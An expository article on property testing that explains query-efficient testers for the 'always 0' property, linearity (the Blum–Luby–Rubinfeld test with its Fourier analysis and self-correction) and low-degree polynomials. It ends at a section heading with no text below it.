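# Property testing: what a few black-box queries can certify about a function

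## What does it mean to test a function with a few queries?

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how much an algorithm can learn about a very large object by reading a very small part of it. The object is usually a function, and the task is to tell whether it has some property, such as always returning 0. The functions of interest have far too many inputs to read every value, so a property tester reads a handful, chosen at least partly at random. It then answers a looser question, whether the function has the property or differs substantially from every function that has it. Goldreich (2017), in *Introduction to Property Testing*, calls this an approximate decision. He compares it to estimating a statistic from a sample, which property testing extends to features that are not statistics of a population.

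Property testing began with a question about software. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, asked whether a user should trust an extremely fast program that they can run but not open up. They proposed a tester that estimates how often the program errs on random inputs, and a corrector that computes the right value on any input, provided that the program does not err too often on average. Rubinfeld and Sudan (1996), in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing*, developed this work further for polynomials. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998), in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, credit Rubinfeld and Sudan with first formulating property testing as a problem in its own right. They then built the general theory, which covers arbitrary properties, graphs as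 well as functions, and the relation between testing a function and learning it.

### The model

Let f be a function that takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. We can picture it as a table with 2^n rows, one for each possible input. The table has eight rows for n = 3 and more than 10^30 for n = 100. The tester has black-box access to f, also called oracle access, which means it can look up the value of f at any input it chooses but gets no other information about f. Each lookup is called a query.

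A property is a set of functions, and f has the property if it belongs to the set. The property "always 0" contains one function. The property of being linear contains 2^n functions, also called parities, one for each subset of the n input bits. Each parity adds up the bits in its subset modulo 2. Any set of functions counts as a property, even one with no short description.

The distance between two functions f and g is the fraction of inputs on which they differ, or equivalently the probability that f(x) ≠ g(x) for a uniformly random input x. The distance from f to a property is its distance to the nearest function that has the property, and f is ε-far from the property if that distance is at least ε. For example, the function on two bits that returns 1 only when both bits are 1 differs from "always 0" on one of the four inputs, so the distance between them is 1/4. Its distance from the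 linear functions is also 1/4, because "always 0" is linear and all four linear functions on two bits differ from it on at least one input.

A tester for a property is a randomised algorithm that receives n, the distance parameter ε and black-box access to f, and that meets two conditions:

- if f has the property, it accepts with probability at least 2/3;
- if f is ε-far from the property, it rejects with probability at least 2/3.

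These probabilities are over the tester's own coin tosses, not over a random choice of f, and both conditions must hold for every f. The figure 2/3 is a convention. Ron (2008) points out in *Property Testing* that one can reduce the chance of error to any δ by multiplying the work by a factor of order log(1/δ), for instance by running the tester many times and taking the majority verdict.

### Why nobody asks for an exact answer

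A function that always returns 0 is hard to distinguish from one that returns 0 everywhere except at a single input chosen at random. Only a query at that input can tell them apart. An algorithm that makes q queries finds it with probability at most q/2^n, and no choice of queries improves the odds, because every answer before the hit is 0 and reveals nothing about where the exception is. An algorithm that identifies each function correctly with probability 2/3 must find the exception with probability at least 1/3, so it needs at least 2^n/3 queries. For n = 100, at a billion queries a second, that takes more than ten trillion years.

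This bound does not apply to a tester, because a tester may either accept or reject a function that lacks the property but is within distance ε of it. The function with one exceptional value is at distance 1/2^n from "always 0", so either answer is correct.

Making only a few queries weakens the verdict. A function f that a tester accepts may still lack the property. We can conclude only that either f is less than ε away from the property or an event of probability at most 1/3 has occurred. This can be shortened to "f is probably not ε-far", where the probability is over the tester's coin tosses, not over f.

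Even when ε is small, a function can differ from "always 0" on many inputs without being ε-far from it. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, it can return 1 on more than 10^28 inputs. By this measure, a program that returns 1 only for a secret password is practically the same as one that always returns 0.

Testing can be far harder under measures of distance that give more weight to rare values. In relative-error testing, the distance is the number of disagreements divided by the number of inputs on which f returns 1, and the tester may also draw random inputs from that set. *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (2025) cites a contrived class of functions that a standard tester handles with zero queries for any constant ε, while a relative-error tester needs exponentially many in n. Conversely, a relative-error tester that makes q queries can be turned into a standard tester that makes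 only on the order of q/ε queries.

Testing is also possible partly because every input counts equally. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between two functions on real numbers by the average size of their difference instead of how often they differ. If a function with the property is changed to take enormous positive and negative values inside one tiny region, the average difference can be as large as one likes, yet a bounded number of queries will almost surely miss the region. The paper therefore has to assume a limit on how large the function's values can be.

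### The simplest tester

For the property "f is always 0", a simple tester queries q inputs chosen independently at random, rejects if any answer is 1, and accepts otherwise. A function that is always 0 always passes. If f is ε-far from the property, it returns 1 on at least a fraction ε of inputs, so one random query misses these inputs with probability at most 1 − ε, and q independent queries all miss them with probability at most (1 − ε)^q.

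For ε = 0.01, 0.99^q must be at most 1/3. The value is 0.3344 with 109 queries and 0.3310 with 110, so 110 queries are enough. This number doesn't depend on n, so it is the same for functions on 20 bits and on 2,000. In general, (1 − ε)^q is at most e^(−εq), so about 1.1/ε queries suffice. The number of queries grows slowly as the allowed chance of error shrinks. Cutting the chance of missing an ε-far function to 1% takes 459 queries, and cutting it to one in a million takes 1,375.

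In the gap, the result depends on which inputs the tester happens to query. If f returns 1 on 0.5% of its inputs, the tester with 110 queries rejects it about 42% of the time, so two runs on the same function may well give different results.

### Kinds of tester

The tester just described has one-sided error, which means that it never rejects a function that has the property. Whenever it rejects, it has therefore found a violation, here an input where f returns 1. A tester with two-sided error may also wrongly reject, which can save queries. Suppose the tester for "always 0" makes only 69 queries and, when all the answers are 0, accepts with probability 2/3 instead of always. It then accepts the all-zero function with probability 2/3. An ε-far function returns 0 on all 69 queries with probability under 1/2, so the tester accepts it with probability under 1/3. Both conditions hold with 41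 fewer queries, but a rejection no longer proves a violation, since the tester sometimes rejects at random.

For some properties no such choice exists. Goldreich and colleagues treat a graph, a set of points some pairs of which are joined by edges, as a function on pairs of points that returns 1 where there is an edge. One of their testers checks whether a graph is k-colourable, meaning that its points can be coloured with k colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. This tester has one-sided error, and each time it rejects, it produces a small piece of the graph that cannot be coloured this way. Another tests whether the graph contains a clique, a set of points all joined to one another, that takes up a given fraction of the graph. A small sample can never rule out a large clique among the points it missed, so two-sided error is unavoidable unless the number of queries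 grows in proportion to the number of points.

A tester can be adaptive, choosing each query based on earlier answers, or non-adaptive, fixing all its queries in advance. Adaptivity does not help in testing for "always 0", because the first nonzero answer already shows that the function lacks the property. An adaptive tester that makes q queries to a 0/1-valued function follows one path through a branching tree of at most 2^q − 1 possible queries. A non-adaptive tester can make all of those queries and then follow the same path, so it needs at most exponentially more queries. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, remarks that often, though not always, neither adaptivity nor two-sided error makes testers more efficient.

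Query complexity is the number of function values a tester reads, not its computing time. The k-colourability tester reads a number of vertex pairs that is polynomial in k/ε and does not depend on the size of the graph, but its running time may be exponential in a power of 1/ε, since it must work out whether the part of the graph it has read is k-colourable. This can be done quickly for two colours. For three or more, Goldreich and colleagues note that a running time polynomial in 1/ε would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists think that no such algorithms exist. Ron observes that researchers in the field often ignore running time and study only queries. Lower bounds on queries are especially strong because they hold even for a tester with unlimited computing power.

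### Why 1/ε queries are the least one can expect

The tester for "always 0" needs about 1/ε queries, and one would guess that every interesting property needs at least that many. Fischer (2024) found no published proof of this in full generality and gave one in *A basic lower bound for property testing*. Suppose that, for some fixed α > 0 and infinitely many input sizes, at least one function has the property and at least one is at distance α or more from it. Then for every ε < α, and for infinitely many input sizes, a tester needs at least a constant times α/ε queries. The bound also holds for adaptive testers, for testers with two-sided error, and for functions with values other than 0 and 1.

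For the proof, let N be the number of inputs, U a function far from the property, and V the function with the property that is nearest to U. Let D be the set of inputs on which U and V differ. For any l inputs in D, form a hybrid by changing V's values on those inputs to U's. Each hybrid is at distance exactly l/N from the property. It is at most that far because it differs from V on only l inputs. If it were nearer, some function with the property would be nearer to U than V is, which contradicts the choice of V. A tester with ε = l/N must therefore accept V and reject every hybrid.

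Queries outside D don't help the tester, because V and the hybrids agree there. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help either, because until a query hits a switched input, every answer is V's and is known in advance. With q queries, there are some l inputs in D that the tester reads with total probability at most ql/|D|. If ql/|D| is below 1/3, the tester accepts V and the hybrid that switches exactly those inputs with probabilities less than 1/3 apart, so it cannot meet both of its conditions. Hence q is at least |D|/(3l).

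For the property "always 0", let U be the function that always returns 1. Then D contains all N inputs and the bound is 1/(3ε), which is 34 queries at ε = 0.01. The testers above use 69 and 110. Setting l = 1 gives N/3, the bound for deciding the property exactly.

A property is trivial to test if no function is far from it. For example, to decide exactly whether a function returns 1 on an even number of inputs, an algorithm must read all 2^n values, since any unread value could change the answer. Yet every function is at most one changed value away from the property, so for any ε above 1/2^n a tester can accept everything without making a query. The same is true of graph connectedness when distance is measured as a fraction of all pairs of points, because any graph on N points can be connected by adding fewer than N edges, out of roughly N² pairs.

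Bshouty and Goldreich (2024), in *On properties that are non-trivial to test*, had earlier proved the 1/ε bound under a stricter condition, that at most 2^(cN) of the 2^N possible functions have the property, for some constant c < 1. Some function is always far from a property that small, so Fischer's theorem includes theirs, as they acknowledge. Fischer's theorem also covers much larger properties, such as returning 1 on at most 60% of inputs. Nearly all functions have this property, so the earlier theorem doesn't apply, but the function that always returns 1 is at distance 0.4 from it, so Fischer's does.

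Some much richer properties than "always 0" also need only this minimum number of queries when ε is small enough. A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its n input bits. *Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) gives a test for k-juntas that uses on the order of k·2^k + 1/ε queries. Once ε is below 1/(k·2^k), the number of queries is on the order of 1/ε, regardless of k and n.

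Random sampling alone usually needs more queries than that. Suppose a property has s members, and a tester queries random inputs and accepts if at least one member agrees with every answer. If f is ε-far from the property, each member agrees with all q answers with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. The probability that any member does is therefore at most s(1 − ε)^q, and about ln(3s)/ε queries bring this down to 1/3. *Quantum Property Testing* gives this general bound, of order (log s)/ε with one-sided error. For "always 0", s = 1 and the bound is the same 110 queries. For the linear functions, s = 2^n, so the bound grows with n, and it is 7,042 queries for n = 100 and ε = 0.01. The lower bound of order 1/ε does not depend on n, and the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld removes n from the upper bound too by choosing related queries.

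## How do three queries show that a function is close to linear?

A tester is not given which of the 2^n subsets of input bits a linear function adds up, but an equivalent definition does not mention the subset. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all inputs x and y, where we add bits modulo 2 and x + y adds the two strings position by position. Every parity satisfies this equation. Conversely, if f satisfies it, the values of f at the n inputs that contain a single 1 determine f everywhere, because every other input is a sum of these. The function f is then the parity of the positions at which a single 1 makes f equal to 1.

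In each round, the tester of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld picks x and y independently and uniformly at random, queries f at x, y and x + y, and rejects if f(x) + f(y) ≠ f(x + y). A linear function passes every round, so the error is one-sided. The tester must be able to choose the third input, because a tester that received only random inputs would almost never find one that is the sum of two others.

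Two queries are not enough to test linearity. Moshkovitz and Minton (2010) point out in *Linearity Testing* that for some functions far from linear, any two values are consistent with some linear function. A two-query tester with one-sided error can therefore never reject them. Two-sided error does not help either. At two distinct nonzero inputs x and y, the values of a randomly chosen parity are independent fair coin flips, and so are the values of a completely random function, which for large n is almost certainly far from linear. A third query at x + y gives the tester something to check, because linearity determines that value from the values at x and y.

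It is less obvious that the test catches functions far from linear, because the equation involves only three inputs at a time, while closeness to linear means that a single parity matches f on most of the 2^n inputs.

### Fourier coefficients

The proof is short if we write bits as signs. Let F(x) = +1 if f(x) = 0 and F(x) = −1 if f(x) = 1. Adding bits modulo 2 then becomes multiplying signs. For each subset S of the positions, let χ_S(x) be the sign form of the parity on S, which is +1 if x has an even number of 1s in S and −1 otherwise.

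The Fourier coefficient f̂(S) is the average of F(x)·χ_S(x) over all inputs x. The product is +1 where f and the parity on S agree and −1 where they differ, so

f̂(S) = 1 − 2 · (distance between f and the parity on S).

The coefficient is 1 if f is that parity, 0 if the two differ on half the inputs, and −1 if they differ everywhere. The 2^n coefficients therefore determine the distance from f to every linear function. If δ is the distance from f to the nearest one, the largest coefficient is 1 − 2δ.

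The proof needs two facts about these coefficients. The first is that F(x) is the sum of f̂(S)·χ_S(x) over all subsets S, so we can rebuild F from its coefficients. For two different subsets S and T, the product of χ_S and χ_T is the parity on the positions that lie in exactly one of them. Any parity on a nonempty set is even on exactly half of all inputs, so this product averages to 0. If S = T, the product is always 1. The 2^n functions χ_S are thus perpendicular directions in the 2^n-dimensional space of tables, and f̂(S) is the component of F in the direction χ_S.

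The second fact is that the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. This is Parseval's equality, a version of Pythagoras's theorem. F(x)² is always 1, so its average is 1. When we expand the square using the first fact, the cross terms average to 0, which leaves the sum of the squared coefficients.

### Why a far function fails

A round accepts when F(x)·F(y)·F(x + y) = 1 and rejects when the product is −1, so the probability of acceptance is 1/2 plus half the average of this product over random x and y.

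Now replace each of the three factors by its sum of Fourier terms. This gives a sum over all triples of subsets S, T and U of

f̂(S) · f̂(T) · f̂(U) · average of χ_S(x)·χ_T(y)·χ_U(x + y).

Since χ_U(x + y) = χ_U(x)·χ_U(y), and x and y are independent, the last average splits into the average of χ_S(x)·χ_U(x) times the average of χ_T(y)·χ_U(y). The first of these is 0 unless S = U, and the second is 0 unless T = U. Only the triples with S = T = U survive, each with average 1, so

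Pr[one round accepts] = 1/2 + 1/2 · Σ f̂(S)³.

Each cube is at most the largest coefficient, 1 − 2δ, times the corresponding square. The squares sum to 1, so the cubes sum to at most 1 − 2δ. A round therefore accepts with probability at most 1/2 + (1 − 2δ)/2 = 1 − δ. This means one round of three queries rejects f with probability at least δ, its distance from linear.

This argument comes from *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues. "Characteristic two" refers to arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld had proved a weaker bound of 2δ/9 by a different method.

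A round thus catches an ε-far function at least as often as a single query does in the test for "always 0", so 110 rounds, or 330 queries, are enough for ε = 0.01, whatever n is. Raskhodnikova's *Sublinear Algorithms* uses 2/ε rounds instead. At ε = 0.01 this takes 600 queries and lowers the chance of missing an ε-far function to about 13%.

### An example with two bits

The earlier example, x1 AND x2, returns 1 only when the first two input bits are both 1, and is at distance 1/4 from linear. Its Fourier coefficients are 1/2 for the empty set, 1/2 for {1}, 1/2 for {2}, −1/2 for {1, 2}, and 0 for every other set. Their squares add up to 1, as they must. Their cubes add up to 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4, so a round accepts with probability 5/8 and rejects with probability 3/8.

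Only the first two bits matter, which leaves 16 equally likely pairs (x, y). If x and y are different and neither is 00, then x, y and x + y are the strings 01, 10 and 11 in some order. Exactly one of them has value 1, so the equation fails. This happens for six pairs, and the equation holds for the other ten, so it fails with probability 6/16 = 3/8.

The general bound gives only 1/4 for this function. The gap comes from the step that replaces every coefficient with the largest one, which is a loose estimate when some coefficients are negative.

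### The exact rejection curve

Bellare and colleagues asked how small the rejection probability can be for a function at a given distance from linear. Counting errors gives part of the answer. Let D be the set of inputs, a fraction δ of the total, on which f differs from the nearest linear function. The linear function always satisfies the equation, and pairs of errors cancel modulo 2, so the test rejects if and only if exactly one or all three of x, y and x + y lie in D.

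Each of the three inputs is uniformly random, and any two of them are independent, so any given pair lies in D with probability δ². Let s be the probability that all three do. Adding the chance of an error at each input gives 3δ. This counts a triple with two errors twice, when it should not count at all, so we subtract 2δ² for each of the three pairs. A triple with three errors now has a count of 3 − 6 = −3 when it should count once, so we add 4s. The result is

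Pr[one round rejects] = 3δ − 6δ² + 4s.

Since s cannot be negative, the rejection probability is at least 3δ(1 − 2δ). For small δ this is nearly 3δ, because each of the three queries has probability δ of hitting an error. At δ = 0.01 the bound is 0.0294, almost three times the bound from the Fourier argument, and the test rejects functions at greater distances at least this often. So 37 rounds are enough for ε = 0.01, which takes 111 queries instead of 330. The simplest tester for "always 0" needs 110.

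Because of the term 4s, functions at the same distance from linear can have very different rejection probabilities. For x1 AND x2, the sum of two inputs in D begins with 00 and so lies outside D. Hence s = 0, and the formula gives 3/8 again. The function that returns 1 when the first two bits are both 0 is also at distance 1/4 from linear, but here the sum of two inputs in D is always in D, so s = 1/16 and the rejection probability is 5/8.

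The quantity 3δ(1 − 2δ) rises to 3/8 at δ = 1/4 and then falls. Bellare and colleagues showed that the lowest possible rejection probability falls with it until δ = 5/16. Their example at that distance returns 1 exactly when the first four bits are 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 or 1111. No two of these five strings add up to a third, so the three queries never all hit errors (s = 0), and the test rejects the function with probability 45/128, or about 35%. This function is further from linear than x1 AND x2, yet the test rejects it slightly less often, because two of the three queries are more likely to hit errors together, and two errors cancel.

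The Fourier bound keeps the curve from following the formula down to 0 at δ = 1/2. Bellare and colleagues also proved, by a longer combinatorial argument, that the test rejects every function at distance 1/4 or more with probability at least 45/128.

| Distance δ from linear | 3δ(1 − 2δ) | Fourier bound δ | Least rejection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
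| 5/16 | 0.352 | 0.313 | 0.352 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | at least 0.352 |
| 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.400 | at least 0.400 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.500 | at least 0.500 |

Bellare and colleagues did not determine the exact minimum rejection rate for functions whose distance from linear is between 5/16 and 1/2, but they built functions by computer whose rejection rates come close to the lower bound. Near 1/2, random functions match the bound.

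When the rejection rate is small, the curve can also be used to estimate δ. If a round rejects f with probability 3%, then f is at distance less than 1/4, and the formula implies that δ is at most about 1.02%. It is also at least 1%, because a round can reject only if at least one of its three queries hits an error, which happens with probability at most 3δ.

Researchers looked for the exact curve because of its use in complexity theory. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the writer encodes the proof so that a verifier who reads a few randomly chosen bits will probably catch a false claim. Some of these encodings are tables of linear functions, which the verifier checks with the linearity test. A better bound on the test's rejection probability leads to stronger results about which optimisation problems are hard to approximate. One is Max-3SAT, which asks for an assignment that satisfies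 as many as possible of a list of three-variable conditions. Using a threshold of 2/9, researchers had shown that approximating Max-3SAT within a factor of 1.014 is NP-hard. The sharper analysis, with its threshold of 45/128, and better proof encodings together raised this factor to 1.038.

### Recovering the right value at a chosen input

Suppose that f is at distance δ from a linear function g, and we need g(x) for a particular input x. If f is wrong at x, querying it there gives the wrong answer every time. The corrector of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld instead picks a random input r and returns f(r) + f(x + r). If f agrees with g at both inputs, the result is g(r) + g(x + r) = g(x). Each of r and x + r is uniformly random on its own, so f is wrong at each with probability δ, and the result is right with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This holds for every x, including those where f is wrong.

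Repeating this with fresh values of r and taking the majority makes mistakes rare. With δ = 0.01, each vote is wrong with probability at most 2%. A majority of five votes, which takes ten queries, is wrong less than once in 10,000 trials, as long as f does not change between queries.

A passed test supports the conclusion that f has few errors but does not locate them, so a user interested in a particular x learns little about f(x). The corrector gives a reliable value at that x. It works for linear functions because their value at any input follows from their values at two inputs that each look random. A property without such a rule may have a good tester but no corrector. The corrector recovers the nearby linear function g rather than f, so it also removes any intended departures from g.

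The method needs δ < 1/4. Two different linear functions differ on exactly half of all inputs, so at most one can be at distance less than 1/4 from a given function. At distance 1/4, several can be equally near. For example, x1 AND x2 is at distance 1/4 from "always 0", from x1 and from x2, and the corrector's votes split evenly on any input that begins with 11.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld had arithmetic programs in mind. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) works through several examples. For a program that computes x mod R, the corrector splits x into two random-looking numbers, runs the program on both and adds the results modulo R. If the program errs on at most 1/5 of inputs, each vote is right with probability at least 3/5. To multiply x by y, the corrector splits both numbers and runs the program on four products. If the error rate is at most 1/16, all four results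 are right with probability at least 3/4.

A linearity test alone can't show that a program computes x mod R, because a program that always returns 0 is linear too. The tester therefore also checks that the program's answer goes up by 1 modulo R when its input goes up by 1. Among linear functions, only x mod R passes this check on every input.

### Other groups and the 2/9 threshold

The equation f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) makes sense for any function between two groups, which are sets with a well-behaved addition, such as the integers modulo 9. A function that always satisfies it is called a homomorphism. The sign trick in the Fourier proof requires single-bit outputs. The original proof does not, and it uses the same votes as the corrector.

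Let r be the probability that a round rejects f, and suppose that r < 2/9. For each x, let g(x) be the most common value of f(x + z) − f(z) over all z. We first show that more than 2/3 of all z give this value. For random z and w, the sums f(x + z) + f(w) and f(x + w) + f(z) each differ from f(x + z + w) with probability r. The two sums are therefore equal with probability at least 1 − 2r > 5/9, and when they are, f(x + z) − f(z) = f(x + w) − f(w). If a fraction P of all z give the value g(x), then z and w give the same value with probability at most P, and also at most P² + (1 − P)². Both bounds must exceed 5/9, so P > 2/3.

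This margin makes g a homomorphism. For any x and y and a random z, each of the following holds with probability above 2/3:

- g(x) = f(x + z) − f(z);
- g(y) = f(x + y + z) − f(x + z);
- g(x + y) = f(x + y + z) − f(z).

The chances of failure add up to less than 1, so some z satisfies all three equations. Adding the first two gives the right-hand side of the third, so g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). Wherever f(x) differs from g(x), more than two thirds of the votes differ from f(x), and each such vote corresponds to a failure of the test. The distance between f and g is therefore at most 3r/2.

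The argument fails at r = 2/9. Take strings of integers modulo 9, and let f round the first integer to the nearest multiple of 3. Rounding respects addition unless both numbers are rounded in the same direction, which happens with probability 2/9. Yet Bellare and colleagues, who credit the example to Coppersmith, report that f is at distance 2/3 from every homomorphism. At some inputs the winning value has exactly two thirds of the votes, and the vote returns f itself, which is not a homomorphism.

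Functions from bit strings to a single bit have no counterpart to the rounding example, and the vote produces a linear function whenever r is below 45/128.

### What a pass rate just above chance implies

A random function passes a round about half the time, but if a 0/1-valued function f passes with probability even 51%, then some linear function matches f on at least 51% of inputs. By the acceptance formula, if the pass rate is 1/2 + η, the cubes of the coefficients add up to 2η. Some coefficient is therefore at least 2η, and the corresponding parity agrees with f on at least a 1/2 + η fraction of inputs.

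That linear function need not be unique. By Parseval's equality, at most 1/(4η²) Fourier coefficients can be as large as 2η, or 2,500 when η = 0.01. The corrector doesn't work when the tested function is this far from linear. The converse also fails, since the function that returns 1 when its first two bits are 0 passes only 3/8 of the time but agrees with the linear function "always 0" on three quarters of inputs.

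When f maps m-bit inputs to n-bit strings, it is linear if every output bit is a parity of the input bits, and the test compares whole strings. A random function then passes with probability only about 2^−n, so for large n a pass rate of 1% is strong evidence of structure. The single-bit argument doesn't help here, because it shows only that each output bit passes at least 1% of the time, and a single bit passes half the time by chance.

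To rephrase the question in terms of sets, let Γ be the set of all strings that consist of an input x followed by f(x). It has 2^m members, and f is linear exactly when the sum of any two members is again a member. If f passes the test with probability 1/K, then a fraction 1/K of the pairs in Γ have their sum in Γ. By the Balog–Szemerédi–Gowers theorem, Γ then has a large subset A for which the set A + A of all sums of two members is not much larger than A, where "large" and "not much larger" allow for factors polynomial in K.

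The remaining step is to show that a set with few distinct sums is mostly made of pieces of a linear space. Katalin Marton conjectured a strong form of this, known as the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. It states that if A + A is at most K times as large as A, then A lies in the union of at most 2K^C shifted copies of a single linear subspace no larger than A, where C is a constant. One of these copies then contains a sizeable part of Γ, and trimming that copy gives the graph of a linear function.

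Ruzsa proved the first bound, 2K²·2^(K⁴) copies, which for K = 100 contains the factor 2 to the power of 100 million. Sanders later reduced this to a bound that grows slightly faster than a polynomial in K. *On a conjecture of Marton* (Gowers, Green and colleagues, 2023) proved the conjecture with C = 12, and volunteers checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean within three weeks. *Improved Exponent for Marton's Conjecture in $\mathbb{F}_2^n$* (Liao, 2024) lowered the exponent to 9, which for K = 100 reduces the bound from 2·10^24 copies to 2·10^18. *Marton's Conjecture in abelian groups with bounded torsion* (Gowers, Green and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to all commutative groups in which adding any element to itself some fixed number of times gives 0.

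For the linearity test, the 2023 theorem implies that a function that passes with probability 1/K agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction c·K^(−C′) of inputs, where the constants c and C′ do not depend on m or n. Gowers and colleagues did not work out C′, and Liao's exponent of 9 does not carry over directly because it is for the covering theorem. At a pass rate of 1%, the guaranteed agreement may be tiny. The guarantee cannot be much better than 1/K in general, because a random function with n output bits passes with probability about 2^−n and, when m is large, agrees with no linear function on noticeably more than a fraction 2^−n of inputs.

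The theorem shows that the linear function exists but doesn't give a fast way to find it. *An algorithmic Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa theorem* (Castro-Silva, Briët and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast algorithm, which also appears in *Algorithmic Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Theorems* (2025). With probability at least 2/3, the algorithm outputs a linear map plus a constant string that agrees with f on a fraction of inputs polynomial in 1/K. It makes on the order of K^(O(log K))·(m + n)²·log(m + n) queries. This number grows with m and n, while a single round of the test always makes three queries. Some growth is unavoidable, since a linear map from m bits to n bits takes mn bits to describe and each query returns only n.

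## How many queries show that a function is close to a low-degree polynomial?

The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term, counting repeats, so x²y + 5x has degree 3. A polynomial of degree at most 1 is a linear function plus a constant. For any fixed d, a tester can check for degree at most d with a number of queries that does not depend on the number of variables. That number does depend heavily on the field, which is a number system where we can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except 0, such as the integers modulo a prime. If the field has many more than d elements, each round takes d + 2 queries. If it contains only 0 and 1, each round takes 2^(d+1), and no tester can use fewer.

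### Evenly spaced points on a line

Let the field be the integers modulo a prime q, and let f take m field elements and return one. For fixed x and h, the inputs x, x + h, x + 2h and so on form a line. Along a line, a polynomial of degree at most d becomes a polynomial p(t) of degree at most d in one variable, the number of steps t. The difference p(t + 1) − p(t) has a degree lower by one, so taking differences d + 1 times always gives 0. For d = 2, three rounds of differences on four successive values give the relation

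−f(x) + 3f(x + h) − 3f(x + 2h) + f(x + 3h) = 0.

For general d, the relation involves d + 2 values, and the coefficient of f(x + ih) is (−1)^(i+1) times the binomial coefficient "d + 1 choose i". Rubinfeld and Sudan's test, introduced in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing*, picks x and h at random, queries these d + 2 points and rejects if the relation fails. No test on a single line can use fewer points, because any d + 1 values fit some polynomial of degree at most d.

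Take q = 11 and f(a, b) = a² + ab, which has degree 2. If x = (1, 2) and h = (3, 1), the test queries (1, 2), (4, 3), (7, 4) and (10, 5), where f is 3, 6, 0 and 7 modulo 11. The left-hand side is −3 + 18 − 0 + 7 = 22, which is 0 modulo 11. Changing any one of the four values breaks the relation, because none of the coefficients is a multiple of 11. For the function a³, which has degree 3, the left-hand side is 6u³, where u is the first coordinate of h. The test therefore rejects a³ whenever u ≠ 0, which happens with probability 10/11.

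Conversely, if q > 2d and f satisfies the relation for every x and h, then f has degree at most d. Goldreich (2016) proves this in two steps in *Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests*. First, the relation implies that f has degree at most d on every line. Second, by induction on the number of variables, f has degree at most d whenever its last variable is fixed at one of 0, 1, …, d, and interpolating between these restrictions gives f as a polynomial of degree at most 2d. Suppose its degree D were more than d. On the line through 0 in direction h, the coefficient of t^D is a nonzero polynomial in h of degree D, which is 0 for at most a fraction D/q of all h. Since D ≤ 2d < q, f would have degree D on some line, which contradicts the first step.

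### How often a round rejects

Goldreich shows that a round rejects a function at distance δ from degree d with probability at least half the smaller of δ and 1/(d + 2)². The proof defines a function g by voting, as in the proof for linear functions between groups. For each direction h, the relation gives a prediction of f(x) from the values of f at the other d + 1 points on the line through x, and g(x) is the most common prediction over all h.

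The main step is to show that two random directions h₁ and h₂ usually give the same prediction. The proof uses the grid of points x + ih₁ + jh₂, with i and j running from 1 to d + 1. The prediction along h₁ uses the values at the points x + ih₁. Each of these values equals its own prediction along h₂, except with probability ρ, the rejection probability of a round. So the prediction along h₁ equals a weighted sum over the whole grid, except with probability (d + 1)ρ. Swapping the two directions gives the same sum, so the two predictions agree except with probability 2(d + 1)ρ. A second grid of the same kind shows that g satisfies the relation everywhere if (2d + 5)(d + 1)ρ < 1. The bound contains 1/(d + 2)² because the number of conditions that must hold at once grows like d².

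For d = 2 and ε = 0.01, a round rejects with probability at least 0.5%, so 220 rounds, or 880 queries, are enough. For d = 100, the guaranteed probability falls to 1 in 20,808, and the same calculation gives 2.3 million queries. Goldreich suspects that the bound is not tight. He also describes a variant by Friedl and Sudan that makes the last query at a random point of the line instead of the next evenly spaced one. If q is at least a constant multiple of d, this variant rejects with probability at least δ/2 or 0.124, whichever is smaller. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, 220 rounds of 102 queries, or 22,440 in total, are then enough.

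### A second table

The line-point test replaces most of these queries with a single lookup in a second table. For each line, this table lists the d + 1 coefficients of a one-variable polynomial of degree at most d, which should equal f on that line. The tester picks a random line and a random point on it, looks up the line's polynomial and the value of f at the point, and accepts if the two agree there.

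The theorems about this test must hold for every possible second table, because its entries may have been chosen to make f pass. The best table lists for each line the polynomial that agrees with f at the most points, and the pass rate is then the average, over all lines, of the fraction of points where the two agree. A tester without the second table can read all q values of f on a random line and compute that fraction directly.

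Large fields help because two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points of a line. If q = 100d, they differ at a random point of the line with probability at least 99%. Different polynomials of degree at most d in m variables also agree on at most a fraction d/q of all inputs. But a polynomial of degree at most d can match any function at d + 1 points of a line, so every function, even a random one, passes the test with probability at least (d + 1)/q if the table is chosen to suit it. A pass rate is evidence of low degree only if it is well above d/q.

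### Why checkable proofs need the test

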